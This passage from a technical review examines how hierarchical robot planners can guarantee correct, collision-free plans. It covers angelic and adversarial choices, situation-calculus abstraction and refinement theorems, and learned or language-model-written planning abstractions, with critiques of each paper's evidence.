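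The largest puzzle had 32 doors and 10,000 sampled positions for the robot. Since each door can be open or closed, the puzzle has $2^{32}\times10^4$ states, about 43 trillion. The planner found a solution whose cost is at most twice the optimum. Only the version that puts off plans with loops could solve puzzles with more than ten doors.

Vega-Brown and Roy compared their planners with ordinary A* and with the original angelic search, but their chart for the puzzle covers only an easy case with two doors, because the other planners couldn't solve harder ones. They did not compare their planners with other task and motion planners. The geometry is also easier than the number of states suggests, since the robot moves in only two dimensions and the doors account for most of the states.

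The guarantee also depends on the sampled positions. The planner searches a finite network of movements between them, and its best plan approaches the true optimum only as the number of samples grows. Even if the network contains no path to the goal, one may exist through a gap that the samples missed.

### Collision-free plans and collision-free execution

A proof about a planned path applies only if the robot follows that path. Wolfe and colleagues' robot replans each arm movement when executing it, using what its sensors detect at that moment, so a proof about the original path wouldn't apply to the new one.

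If the robot does follow the planned path but drifts slightly, some extra clearance is enough. Suppose no point of the robot is ever more than $e$ away from where the plan puts it. The clearance along the path is at least $(d(q_1)+d(q_2)-L)/2$, so the real movement is safe if

$$L+2e<d(q_1)+d(q_2).$$

In the earlier example, $L$ was 16 cm and the clearances were 10 cm and 7 cm, so the proof still holds if the robot drifts by less than 5 mm.

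A robot needs more clearance when obstacles can move. If people near the robot never move faster than $v$, it can safely move for a time $\Delta t$ as long as $L+v\,\Delta t$ is less than its present clearance. A person walking at 1 metre per second can reduce the clearance by 10 cm in a tenth of a second. At that speed, a ten-second motion would require more than 10 metres of clearance, so planners usually rely on predictions of where people will go.

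*ColNav* (2026) checks a robot's planned movements against the predicted paths of moving obstacles, allowing for errors in the predictions. Its most cautious version avoided collisions and reached the goal more often than the other methods in every scenario. When the obstacles changed course, the best of the other methods succeeded in 65 percent of trials with less sensor noise and 30 percent with more. Each success rate comes from only 20 trials, so even 20 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of more than 10 percent. With five obstacles and 35 candidate paths, ColNav took 22 milliseconds per check, while a simpler checker that tests separate moments took 2.

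*Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (2026) proves an upper limit on the probability of a collision. The exact effect of disturbances such as gusts of wind is unknown, so the planner calculates a set of probability distributions that contains the true one. It accepts a state only if the probability of avoiding a collision is high enough under every distribution in the set. The check applies to one state at a time, so small risks add up over a long movement, as they do over a long option in reinforcement learning.

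## What changes when the environment decides part of the outcome?

In angelic semantics, the planner makes every choice that a high-level plan leaves open. But a robot can't choose whether a gust of wind pushes it off course or a tyre goes flat. A planner that treats such events as its own choices can prove that a plan works when it may well fail.

### A slippery step

Suppose the floor at location 4 is wet. When the robot leaves 4, it may arrive at 5 or slip to 6, and it can't influence which. Location 2 is still forbidden, so the planner has removed every move into it.

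```
    1 ---+---> 4 ---> 5 or 6
         |
         +---> 3 ---> 6              5 ---> 7
```

If Cross's reachable set includes every state in which Cross might end, the set is $\{5,6\}$, as before. Location 5 is in this set, so $\{5\}$ looks like a true pessimistic description. Finish leads from 5 to 7, so the planner commits to "Cross, then Finish". But if the robot slips to 6, it can't execute Finish. The commitment theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that primitive actions are deterministic.

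To separate the two kinds of choice, we can describe Cross by a list of sets, one for each of the planner's options. The route through 3 gives $\{6\}$ and the route through 4 gives $\{5,6\}$. The plan works if Finish can start from every state in at least one of these sets. Neither set meets this condition. On a dry floor the list would be $\{6\}$ and $\{5\}$, and $\{5\}$ would meet it. The ordinary reachable set is the union of the sets on the list, which is $\{5,6\}$ in both cases, so we can't use it to tell a dry floor from a wet one.

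The slip is a demonic choice, also called adversarial or devilish, so the plan must withstand every response. If $r$ is the planner's choice, $e$ the environment's response and $\text{Out}(r,e)$ the resulting state, a reliable plan needs

$$\exists r\;\forall e\quad \text{Out}(r,e)\in G.$$

The false proof shows only that some choice and some response together lead to the goal. Reversing the order to "for every response $e$ there is a choice $r$" is also too weak, because it lets the planner choose after seeing the response. Suppose two corridors lead to the goal and someone always blocks one of them. The other is always free, but a robot that must pick a corridor before it can see which one is blocked has no choice that is sure to work.

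In a longer plan, the planner and the environment take turns. If the map had an arrow from 6 to 5, a robot that slipped could walk from 6 to 5 and then to 7, so the plan could still succeed despite the wet floor. The robot's next move would then depend on where it ended up, which a fixed sequence of primitive actions can't express. A refinement therefore has to be a strategy, meaning a rule that gives the next action for each possible sequence of events so far.

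### Relating two models of the same world

In *Abstraction in Situation Calculus Action Theories*, Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance model the abstract and detailed levels separately and define how the two models must correspond. They write both models in the situation calculus, a logical language with axioms for when each action is possible and how it changes the facts. This first version of their framework assumes a deterministic environment.

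A refinement mapping connects the abstract model to the detailed one. It assigns each abstract action a program built from detailed actions, and the program may leave choices to the agent. In the example of a delivery to a café, "deliver" becomes "unload, then get a signature". The mapping also translates each abstract fact into a condition on the detailed facts, so "delivered" becomes "unloaded and signed".

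The models match if their initial situations stand in a relation called bisimulation. For any abstract situation and detailed situation that this relation pairs up, three things must be true:

1. The two situations agree on every abstract fact, as translated by the mapping.
2. If an abstract action is possible in the abstract situation, some run of its program can finish from the detailed situation, and the relation also pairs up the two results.
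3. If some run of an action's program can finish from the detailed situation, the action is possible in the abstract situation, and the relation again pairs up the two results.

A set of axioms that leaves some facts open has several models, each of which settles those facts differently. An abstraction is sound if every model of the detailed axioms has a matching model of the abstract axioms. A proof at the abstract level that a plan reaches its goal then guarantees that some refinement reaches it too. An abstraction is complete if every model of the abstract axioms has a matching detailed model. Then, if the detailed axioms imply that some refinement of an abstract plan works, the abstract axioms imply that the plan works.

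The abstraction in the café delivery example from *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* is sound but not complete. Priority shipments may not use route B, and the abstract axioms don't determine whether shipment 123 has priority. The detailed axioms imply that it does, because the shipment is express and the mapping counts every express shipment as a priority one. So there is an abstract model in which the shipment can take route B, but no detailed model matches it. This doesn't harm a planner that requires proof, because it can't prove that route B works and so takes route C.

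### Splitting an action in two

*Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2023) extends the framework so that the agent chooses each action and the environment determines the reaction. When the agent drives somewhere, for instance, the reaction is either "flat tyre" or "no flat tyre". Whether the agent can start an action must not depend on the reaction, and at least one reaction must be possible whenever the agent can start.

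The mapping now gives each abstract action two programs. One contains only what the agent does. The other also includes the environment's reactions at the detailed level and specifies which abstract reaction each completed run counts as. The two programs must be able to end in exactly the same situations, so that every outcome the agent may face has a corresponding abstract reaction.

Banihashemi and colleagues distinguish weak plans, which reach the goal if the environment cooperates, from strong plans, which reach it whatever the environment does. A strong plan is a strategy $f$ that wins from the initial situation. It wins from a situation $s$ if one of two things is true:

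- $f$ tells the agent to stop, and the goal holds in $s$.
- $f$ gives an action that is possible in $s$, and $f$ wins from every situation that a reaction to this action can produce.

The strategy must also finish after finitely many steps, so it can't postpone the goal forever.

### Driving with a spare tyre

The main example has six locations. A driver starts at location 11 and wants to reach location 13. A tyre may go flat on any road, and the car can't continue until the driver fixes it. Only the starred locations have a spare tyre.

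```
             31*
            /   \
         21*     22*
        /   \   /   \
      11 --- 12 --- 13
```

At the detailed level, the driver can drive along a road, fix a flat or wait. The abstract model combines the first two into one action, "drive and try to fix", whose program is to drive to the next location and then fix the tyre if it is flat and a spare is available. This action has three possible reactions: no flat, a flat that the driver fixes, and a flat that the driver can't fix.

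The short route 11-12-13 is a weak plan. If the tyre goes flat on the way to 12, the driver is stuck, because 12 has no spare. With a 10 percent chance of a flat on each road, this plan fails one time in ten. The long route 11-21-31-22-13 is a strong plan. Every stop before the last has a spare, and a flat on arrival at 13 no longer matters. (The rule that Banihashemi and colleagues print for this strategy omits the last leg, because it sends the driver only to locations with a spare and 13 has none. Adding an exception for the destination corrects it.)

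At the abstract level, the strong plan is four drives in a row. The detailed version has to branch, because the driver fixes the tyre only if it is flat. Each of the three stops may or may not involve a flat, so the plan covers eight sequences of four to seven actions each.

The 2023 framework guarantees that such a refinement exists:

The strategy refinement theorem applies under two conditions. The abstract and detailed models must match, and whenever an abstract action's program can finish at all, the agent must have a strategy that makes it finish whatever the environment does. Then, if the agent has a winning strategy for a goal in the abstract model, that strategy has a refinement that wins in the detailed model.

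This holds because the agent can follow the abstract strategy and carry out each action with the strategy that makes its program finish. The agent may not control where the program ends, but some abstract reaction corresponds to the result, and the new abstract and detailed situations match again. The abstract strategy wins against every reaction, so it provides a next action. It reaches the goal after finitely many actions, and because the situations match, the translated goal holds at the detailed level.

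The driving example meets the second condition because each program is a single drive followed by at most one repair. Every run finishes, so the driver doesn't have to look ahead. The theorem also extends from goals to tasks such as "go to 31 and then to 13", as long as the abstract task doesn't run several actions at once.

### Assigning a choice to the wrong side

On the wet floor, the theorem's second condition prevents the false proof. Suppose a modeller defines an abstract action "Cross to 5", with the program "go to 4, leave it, and be at 5". If the robot slips to 6, the program gets stuck, so its only completed run ends at 5. Bisimulation ignores unfinished runs, so the two models match, and "Cross to 5, then Finish" wins in the abstract model. But the theorem doesn't apply, because the robot can't guarantee that the program will finish.

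A modeller can also make the opposite mistake and treat the robot's choice as the environment's. On a dry floor, the robot decides whether Cross ends at 5 or 6. If the abstract model lists these two outcomes as reactions of the environment, no abstract strategy wins, because the environment might pick 6. In the detailed model, the robot can still win by taking the route 1-4-5. This mistake is the safer of the two because it can hide a solution but never produces a false proof. Banihashemi and colleagues rule it out with an optional condition that the environment must be able to bring about every reaction the abstract model lists for it.

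### Violations between two matching situations

Bisimulation compares the two models only when an abstract action has finished. If a tyre goes flat on the way to 21 and the driver fixes it there, the abstract facts are the same as if nothing had happened. Only the name of the reaction records the flat, and goals can't refer to reactions. If 21 is in a tunnel where no car may stand with a flat tyre, the long route still wins in the abstract model and the theorem still guarantees a refinement, but that refinement may break the tunnel rule.

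The relation accounts for such a rule if the detailed model enforces it. In the café delivery, express shipments are not allowed to pass through L3, a location halfway along route B. The detailed model closes the roads to L3 to them, so the program for route B can't finish. The models then match only if the abstract model also rules out route B.

The tunnel needs more care because the driver can't prevent a flat tyre. If any possible result of an action is forbidden, the modeller has to remove the whole action. Deleting only the forbidden result would imply that tyres never go flat on the way to 21. That model would still meet the formal requirements, since the reaction "no flat" remains, but proofs based on it wouldn't hold for the real car. Under the correct rule, the driver can't go to 21. The only other road from 11 leads to 12, where there is no spare, so no strategy wins.

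The environment may also change during an abstract action. In another example by Banihashemi and colleagues, roads close for repairs and open again. To keep the model simple, they let roads close or open only when the agent checks their status, so a road never closes during a trip. They note that a more realistic model would include closures among the environment's possible reactions to a trip.

### A condition on every step

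In *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning*, Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) propose a version of the downward refinement property that also applies partway through an action. A labelling function $\mathcal{L}$ maps each detailed state $s$ to an abstract state $\mathcal{L}(s)$. A policy $\pi$ picks the next action in each state, and $\text{exec}(s,\pi)$ is the set of states that can follow $s$ under that policy.

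A problem has the nondeterministic downward refinement property if, for every policy $\pi^{\text{high}}$ that solves the abstract problem, some policy $\pi^{\text{low}}$ solves the detailed problem and takes only permitted steps. For every state $s$ that $\pi^{\text{low}}$ can reach and every $s'$ in $\text{exec}(s,\pi^{\text{low}})$, this means that

$$\mathcal{L}(s')\in \text{exec}\big(\mathcal{L}(s),\pi^{\text{high}}\big)\cup\{\mathcal{L}(s)\}.$$

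Each detailed step thus either stays in the current abstract state or moves to one that the abstract policy allows next.

Suppose we label locations 1, 3 and 4 "west" and location 2 "stairwell", while 5, 6 and 7 keep their own names. The abstract policy goes from west to 5 and then to 7. This time the model includes the moves into 2, so we can see whether the condition rules them out.

| Map | Possible path | Labels | Permitted? |
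|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1-2-5 | west, stairwell, 5 | No |
| Second version | 1-4-5 | west, west, 5 | Yes |
| Wet floor | 1-4-5 or 1-4-6 | west, west, then 5 or 6 | No |

The property holds only on the second version of the map, which is also the only one where the robot is sure to reach 7 safely. But this depends on the labels. If location 2 is also labelled "west", the route 1-2-5 has the labels west, west and 5, and the condition permits it. The property then holds on the basic map too, although the only route to 7 goes through the stairwell.

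The abstract states therefore have to separate forbidden locations from permitted ones, so that no state contains both. If the abstract policy then never enters a forbidden state, the detailed policy that the property guarantees is safe at every step. This is because the robot starts in a permitted abstract state, and each step either keeps it there or takes it to another state that the abstract policy can reach. Events between steps, such as a collision during a short arm movement, still need a separate check.

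Chen and colleagues also define a solution differently. Their policies must reach the goal with probability 1, while a winning strategy in the 2023 framework must reach it against every possible sequence of reactions. Suppose the robot could walk back from 6 to 1 and cross the wet floor again. If it slips half the time, the chance of ten slips in a row is about one in a thousand, and the chance of slipping forever is zero. "Try until you arrive at 5" is therefore a solution under Chen and colleagues' definition, but it isn't a winning strategy in the 2023 framework because an adversary could make the robot slip every time. Banihashemi and colleagues leave repeated attempts to future work.

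### BISON, a system that learns both levels

Chen and colleagues' system, BISON, learns an abstract policy and a detailed one from demonstrations by a robot arm. It first labels the states in each demonstration, then works backwards from the goal to find the facts that each action relies on, and replaces the names of particular objects with variables. For sorting blocks by colour, this produces two rules. If the arm is holding a block and the block's target is clear, it places the block there. If the gripper is empty and some block is not yet at its target, the arm picks that block up. A small neural network, with fewer than 33,000 parameters, turns these abstract actions into arm movements.

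They trained BISON on 200 three-object demonstrations in each of eight simulated environments (four tasks in two versions each) and tested it with one to ten objects. In one version of each task, objects that have reached their target may suddenly jump elsewhere. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the robot reached the goal.

| Task | Without jumps | With jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Sort blocks by colour | 99 | 95 |
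| Sort blocks while new ones arrive | 97 | 62 |
| Have a machine colour blocks at random, then sort them | 54 | 99 |
| Get blocks of the right colours from a random dispenser | 65 | 64 |

BISON averaged 79 percent. The next best method used the same kind of network but computed a new abstract policy whenever it got stuck, and it couldn't handle the dispenser task at all. Two pretrained vision-language-action models solved nothing, though they worked from images and text while the other methods received processed descriptions of the objects.

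The colouring task can hardly be easier with jumps than without them, so the 54 percent probably reflects poor training runs. Chen and colleagues trained only three models per environment and report that many failures occurred while the network was carrying out an abstract action, in states unlike those it had trained on.

They define the new refinement property but don't check whether it holds in any of these environments. They assume that the abstraction gives useful guidance, list this assumption as a limitation, and offer no guarantee for the learned network. In the four versions with jumps, the property can't hold once there are several objects, because a jump changes the abstract state in a way that the abstract model doesn't include. BISON did about as well in those versions as in the other four. Its rules depend only on the current state, so it handles a displaced block like any other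 block that needs moving.

Chen and colleagues prove their result only for the abstract level. They show that a finite set of demonstrations is enough to learn rules that work for any number of objects, if the agent can achieve the parts of a goal independently and in any order, and each part needs only a policy of limited size. BISON's rules solved abstract problems with 10,000 blocks in a few seconds, while the planner LAMA struggled with a few hundred blocks under a limit of 100 seconds. These times don't include the arm's movements.

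BISON already computes the abstract state as it runs, so it could check each new state against those its abstract policy allows. This would detect a robot that had already entered the stairwell. Preventing it from entering would require proving in advance which movements the network can produce.

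## Where do correct descriptions of high-level actions come from?

The guarantees of angelic semantics hold only if the descriptions of the HLAs are true. Otherwise, a planner may discard plans that work or commit to plans that fail.

One way to get a description is to carry out an HLA many times and record where it ends. If actions are deterministic and the robot crosses once from location 1 to 5, then $\{5\}$ is a true pessimistic description of Cross from 1. But a thousand crossings that end at 5 or 6 don't prove that $\{5,6\}$ is a true optimistic description, because an untried route may end somewhere else.

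Most pessimistic descriptions cover many start states. For example, "the robot can take the bottle whenever the bottle is on the shelf and the gripper is empty" covers every arrangement of the shelf, but one successful attempt proves it for only one arrangement.

A modeller can instead derive the descriptions logically from the primitive actions. This proves that the descriptions are correct, but the proof applies to the real robot only as far as the model of the primitive actions is accurate.

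### What can go wrong when a modeller leaves something out

In *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions*, Srivastava, Russell and Pinto (2016) start from a detailed model they assume is correct. They then remove facts from its states or arguments from its actions and examine how this affects the plans.

In their main example, a robot uses the action "place" to put a block at a location, approaching from the left or the right. If the gripper is holding the block, the block ends up at the location. The gripper ends up on the side the robot approached from.

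Suppose the modeller omits whether the gripper is holding the block. The abstract state then doesn't determine whether "place" will move the block, so the most accurate description possible is that the block may or may not move. If a plan has to work under both outcomes, no plan is guaranteed to move a block. Problems that require moving one become unsolvable, though in the detailed model the robot can solve them by picking the block up and then placing it.

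This abstraction also lacks the Markov property, which means that the present state determines what can follow, whatever happened before. To define it, let $[a](s)$ contain every abstract state that action $a$ can lead to from some detailed state matching $s$. For two actions, the Markov property requires

$$[a_1;a_2](s)=[a_2]\big([a_1](s)\big).$$

If $a_1$ is "pick up" and $a_2$ is "place", the left side has one outcome, in which the block has moved. The right side has two, because the abstract state after "pick up" doesn't show that the robot is holding the block.

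Srivastava and colleagues prove that an abstraction has the Markov property if it keeps every fact that an action's preconditions and conditional effects depend on. Models of robots rarely meet this condition. In the standard "blocks world" of planning research, a robot can pick up any block that has nothing on top of it, so a planner may produce plans in which other blocks obstruct the arm. They point out that the model would be accurate for a robot that lifts blocks by suction or with a magnet and is either infinitely tall or hangs from an infinitely high ceiling.

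Adding failure as a possible outcome is not an easy fix. In an earlier version of the paper, Srivastava and colleagues describe a robot that has to empty a dishwasher where a spatula blocks every grasp of a plate. To list everything that might happen when the robot reaches for the plate, a modeller who didn't know the exact positions or the arm's path would have to include broken dishes all over the kitchen.

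Dropping an argument has a different effect from dropping a fact. If the modeller removes the direction from "place", the gripper may end up on the left or the right of the block. The robot can choose the side it approaches from, so the choice is angelic. The abstract model has to record this to keep the problem solvable, because if the environment made the choice, no plan could guarantee that the gripper ends up on the left.

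In general, the robot chooses the missing argument, and the hidden facts then determine the result. As with the wet floor, this gives a list of sets, one for each of the robot's options. Without the direction, "place" has two sets, {gripper on the left} and {gripper on the right}. Without the fact about holding, each option has a set with two outcomes, one in which the block moves and one in which it doesn't.

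Such a list can take too long to compute. Putting down a block may obstruct the robot's access to others, depending on their exact shapes and positions. For these cases, Srivastava and colleagues propose marking an effect as undetermined, for example "this action may add some obstructions". All effects not marked this way are guaranteed. A geometry program works out the undetermined effects for a particular plan and reports any obstruction to the planner, as in the 2014 system that connects a task planner with a motion planner.

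### Three checks for a finished abstraction

One can also check a finished abstract model directly against the detailed one, using the refinement mapping from the bisimulation framework. Banihashemi, Lespérance and Mancanelli, in *An Incremental Method for Synthesizing Action Theory Abstractions* (2026), build on an earlier theorem that an abstraction is sound exactly when it passes three checks:

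1. **Initial facts.** The detailed model implies the translation of everything the abstract model assumes about the start.
2. **Executability.** The translated precondition of each abstract action is true exactly when some run of the action's program can finish.
3. **Effects.** Whenever a run of the program finishes, the abstract facts that are then true are exactly those the abstract model predicts.

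The second and third checks must succeed in every situation that the agent can reach by completing abstract actions.

Suppose a modeller defines "Cross to 5" on the basic map as the route 1-2-5, with the precondition "the robot is at 1". If the door between 2 and 5 may be closed, the abstraction fails the executability check, because the precondition can be true when the program can't finish. Adding "the door is open" to the precondition fixes the abstraction.

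Suppose the modeller defines Cross as a choice between 1-2-5 and 1-3-6, with the effect "the robot is at 5". This definition fails the effects check because one run ends at 6. But for an angelic planner, $\{5\}$ is a true pessimistic description of Cross when the door is open, so the check is stricter than the commitment theorem requires.

### Building an abstraction step by step

The method of Banihashemi and colleagues applies these checks while an engineer is designing the abstraction. At each step, the engineer proposes new actions or facts, defines them in terms of existing ones, and marks what to drop. The method either derives the new preconditions and effects or rejects the step with an explanation. If every step is sound, the final model is a sound abstraction of the original, so checking each step against the previous one is enough.

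One example is a travel-booking system. To book a hotel room, a customer selects it, applies a reward card if they belong to the hotel's reward plan, and pays. An engineer wants to combine these steps into one action, "book a hotel room".

The method finds the new action's precondition by working backwards. Paying requires a selected room and a means of payment. The first step meets the first requirement by selecting a room, but selecting a room requires it to be available. "Book a hotel room" therefore requires an available room and a means of payment. The method derives the effects in a similar way. After the booking, the room is no longer available, and members of the reward plan gain 100 points.

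Next, the engineer replaces the facts "selected" and "paid" with a single fact, "booked", and then replaces the exact number of points with "has a reward benefit", which is true if a customer belongs to the plan and has at least 100 points. This step is sound because every booking gives a member 100 points and no action takes any away, so a member has the benefit after any booking, whatever the earlier balance.

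Suppose the system also lets customers redeem 100 points. One member has 100 points and another has 200, so both have the benefit and look the same in the abstract model. After each redeems 100 points, only the second still has the benefit. The effect of redeeming depends on the points balance, which the abstract model leaves out, so the method rejects the step. The engineer could include the balance in the model instead.

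This is the same failure of the Markov property as in the block example, and it can arise only when the engineer drops facts. Banihashemi and colleagues prove that their method always gives a sound abstraction when the engineer adds facts or combines actions into programs without loops or open choices.

The method doesn't yet cover programs with loops, such as Navigate, which repeats single moves until the robot arrives. Working backwards through a loop may never end unless someone finds a fact that stays true in every round. The method also doesn't yet cover programs that leave a choice open, as Cross does with its route. Software to automate the checks is also future work, and an engineer still has to decide which details matter.

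*A Syntactic Approach to Computing Complete and Sound Abstraction* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) automates more of the construction. Given a detailed model and a mapping, its method calculates the abstract model's initial facts, preconditions and effects by rewriting formulas, and the result is always sound and complete. The abstract model can use whole numbers, so it could record how many blocks are on top of a particular block without recording which ones. However, the method restricts which programs may implement an abstract action, and a person still has to supply the mapping.

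### Learning descriptions from demonstrations

Robots can also learn which facts and actions to use. In *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning*, Silver, Chitnis and colleagues (2022) give a program 50 to 200 demonstrations of a task and a correct model of the robot's detailed actions. The program learns abstract facts, abstract actions, and ways to sample details such as the position of a grasp.

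A learned action can meet either of two conditions. Let $\alpha(x)$ be the abstract state that matches a detailed state $x$, and let $F(\alpha(x),\omega)$ be the abstract state that action $\omega$ is supposed to produce. If the robot carries out $\omega$ with details $\theta$, it arrives in the detailed state $f(x,\omega,\theta)$. The conditions are:

$$\text{Strong:}\quad \forall x\;\exists\theta\quad \alpha\big(f(x,\omega,\theta)\big)=F(\alpha(x),\omega)$$

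$$\text{Weak:}\quad \exists x\;\exists\theta\quad \alpha\big(f(x,\omega,\theta)\big)=F(\alpha(x),\omega)$$

Here $x$ ranges over the detailed states in which the abstract model allows $\omega$. For "take the bottle", these are the states in which the bottle is on the shelf and the gripper is empty. The strong condition requires a working grasp for every arrangement of the shelf in these states, while the weak condition requires one for at least one arrangement.

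If every action meets the strong condition, the planner can refine an abstract plan from beginning to end without backtracking, because each action works from whatever matching state the previous one produces. Under the weak condition, an action may work only from states that the previous action never produces.

Silver and colleagues give up the strong condition because learned abstractions usually lose important geometric information. The weak condition provides neither of the bounds that angelic semantics needs. An abstract plan that reaches the goal may have no refinement. A failed abstract search also doesn't prove that the problem is unsolvable, because the solution may need an action that the program hasn't learned.

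The planner therefore has to search at both levels. It generates an abstract plan, samples details for each action in turn, and uses the detailed model to check whether the result matches the expected abstract state. If no sample works, it returns to the previous action and tries other details for it. If the plan fails, it generates another. As in angelic search, checking against the detailed model keeps a false description from producing a wrong concrete plan, though the planner may still miss a solution.

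Silver and colleagues also ran the planner with only the first abstract plan, to measure how much the additional ones help. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved within ten seconds, averaged over ten training runs with 50 problems each.

| Task | Several abstract plans | First plan only |
|---|---|---|
| Place blocks along a line | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Build towers of blocks | 98.4 | 98.2 |
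| Wash, dry, paint and store objects | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Assemble parts with tools | 96.8 | 42.8 |

In the first three tasks, the first abstract plan was almost always good enough. In the tool task, which has physical constraints that the learned facts can't express, the planner solved fewer than half of the problems without further abstract plans.

The tower task also shows how the program learns. It begins with the facts that appear in the goals, such as "block 1 is on block 2". With these alone, the planner tries to stack blocks without picking them up, and it solved 3.2 percent of the tower problems. The program then adds facts one at a time, choosing whichever most reduces its estimate of the planning time. The first new fact amounts to "the robot is holding this block". The planner now picks blocks up, but tries to take one from under another. The next fact is "nothing is on top of this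 block", after which the planner tries to hold two blocks at once. Adding "the hand is empty" prevents this.

The program estimates the planning time without trying to refine any plans. It assumes that the demonstrations are nearly as short as possible, so an abstract plan shorter than the demonstration probably can't work, because otherwise the demonstrator would have used it.

For comparison, Silver and colleagues tested a program that chose facts by how accurately the resulting actions predicted the demonstrations. In the tower task, the original facts and "holding" were enough to predict them, so the program did not need to add "nothing on top" or "hand empty". This is probably because the demonstrators never tried to pick up a covered block or hold two blocks at once. When the examples include only successful actions, a description can fit all of them and still allow actions that always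 fail.

### Abstractions written by language models

Language models can propose an abstraction from a description of the problem. In *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025) gave GPT-4o a detailed planning model and a purpose in plain English, such as leaving out the view from a hotel room, and asked it to write the abstract model. Experts scored the share of necessary changes it made correctly across five attempts at each example.

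With a worked example in the prompt, GPT-4o averaged almost 100 percent at removing an unwanted argument and about 97 percent at merging alternative actions. It averaged about 80 percent at combining a sequence of actions into one and about 61 percent at merging several alternative sequences. Most mistakes in that last task were in the new facts that had to replace combinations of old ones.

GPT-4o is several generations behind today's models, so its scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The testing method is a more lasting limitation. One program checked the syntax and a planner looked for a solution to the abstract problem, but finding a solution doesn't show that the solution has a refinement. Banihashemi and colleagues also didn't ask GPT-4o for a mapping between the abstract and concrete models, which the three soundness checks require.

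Cui, Xia and colleagues (2026) do test refinement in *Abstraction Generation for Generalized Planning with Pretrained Large Language Models*. They ask for an abstraction that works for a whole family of problems, such as carrying any number of balls between rooms. For the ball problems, a suitable abstraction records how many balls are not yet in the right room, whether the robot is carrying a ball, and whether it is in a room where it should pick one up or put one down.

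For each proposal, their program tests whether a solver can find an abstract solution, whether this solution works on the abstract version of each training problem, whether each abstract action can be replaced by a detailed one, and whether the resulting plan reaches the goal. If a test fails, the program sends the error to the language model and asks for a correction, up to ten times. The table gives the percentage of new problems solved, averaged over four runs with ten problems each.

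| Problem family | GPT-5.2, no corrections | GPT-5.2, with corrections | Gemini 3, with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver newspapers | 70 | 100 | 50 |
| Stack items by weight | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| Ferry cars between islands | 15 | 100 | 100 |
| Carry balls with two grippers | 0 | 85 | 30 |
| Operate lifts | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hike through a forest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

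The two complete failures are partly due to the notation. In the spanner problems, GPT-5.2 proposed the sensible abstract action "walk to a spanner", but this may take several steps, and the method allows only one detailed action for each abstract one. GPT-5.2's output also often treated a one-way corridor as two-way. The forest problems need the distance between two points, which the notation can't express.

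Cui and colleagues call an abstraction approximately sound if it is sound for a given finite set of problems. Its solution is guaranteed to work on those problems, but not on others. They tested each final abstraction on only ten new problems. An abstraction that fails on 10 percent of the problems in its family would still have about a 35 percent chance ($0.9^{10}$) of solving all ten problems in a random sample.

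### Learning from a robot's own experience

A robot can also learn an abstraction without demonstrations or a language model. In *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data*, Dogangun, Kilic and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm make 160,000 random moves with blocks on a table. They trained a neural network to predict how each move changes the blocks' positions. Inside the network, the information passes through a layer of zeros and ones, and these digits became the abstract facts.

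The same abstract action can have different results from states that look alike in the abstract model. Dogangun and colleagues therefore record how often each result occurred. They generate 100 versions of the abstract model and run an ordinary planner on each. Each version gives every action a single result, chosen at random according to the recorded frequencies. The planner treats that result as certain, so its plans may rely on results that won't occur from the actual start state.

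A second network, without the restriction to zeros and ones, predicts where the blocks will end up under each plan. The system accepts a plan if the predicted final positions are within 7 cm of the goal, and an execution counts as successful if the real positions are within 5 cm. If the system rejects all the plans, it searches with the detailed predictions instead.

Of the accepted plans, 94.2 percent succeeded, and 90.9 percent of the rejected plans would have failed. The test therefore makes both of the errors that false descriptions cause, accepting some plans that fail and rejecting some that would have worked. Rejecting a workable plan does less harm here, because the system can still find a solution by detailed search.

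The abstract level solved about 60 percent of the problems in an average of 6 milliseconds, while detailed search took almost a second. But the whole system's success rate fell from 82 percent on problems made with two random moves to 60 percent with five. When the robot observed the result of its first action and planned again, success on the five-move problems rose to 72 percent.

Both networks learned from the same random moves, which included few rare but important situations. The second network may therefore miss a mistake for the same reason the first one made it. It also compares only the final positions with the goal, so a plan can pass even if the arm hits something on the way.

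### Combining proposals with proofs

A learned model or a language model doesn't have to be reliable if another program can prove its proposals correct. Banihashemi and colleagues suggest that language models could propose the mapping, the abstract facts and the programs for the abstract actions, and that their stepwise method could then accept or reject them. A bad proposal would waste some computing time but wouldn't lead to a false guarantee.

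The same approach could work for pessimistic descriptions. A language model might propose that the robot can take the bottle whenever nothing stands within 20 cm of it. A program would have to prove that every such arrangement has a collision-free grasp, or find an arrangement without one. If the proof fails because 20 cm is too little, the modeller can try 30 cm, which makes the description easier to prove but applies to fewer situations.
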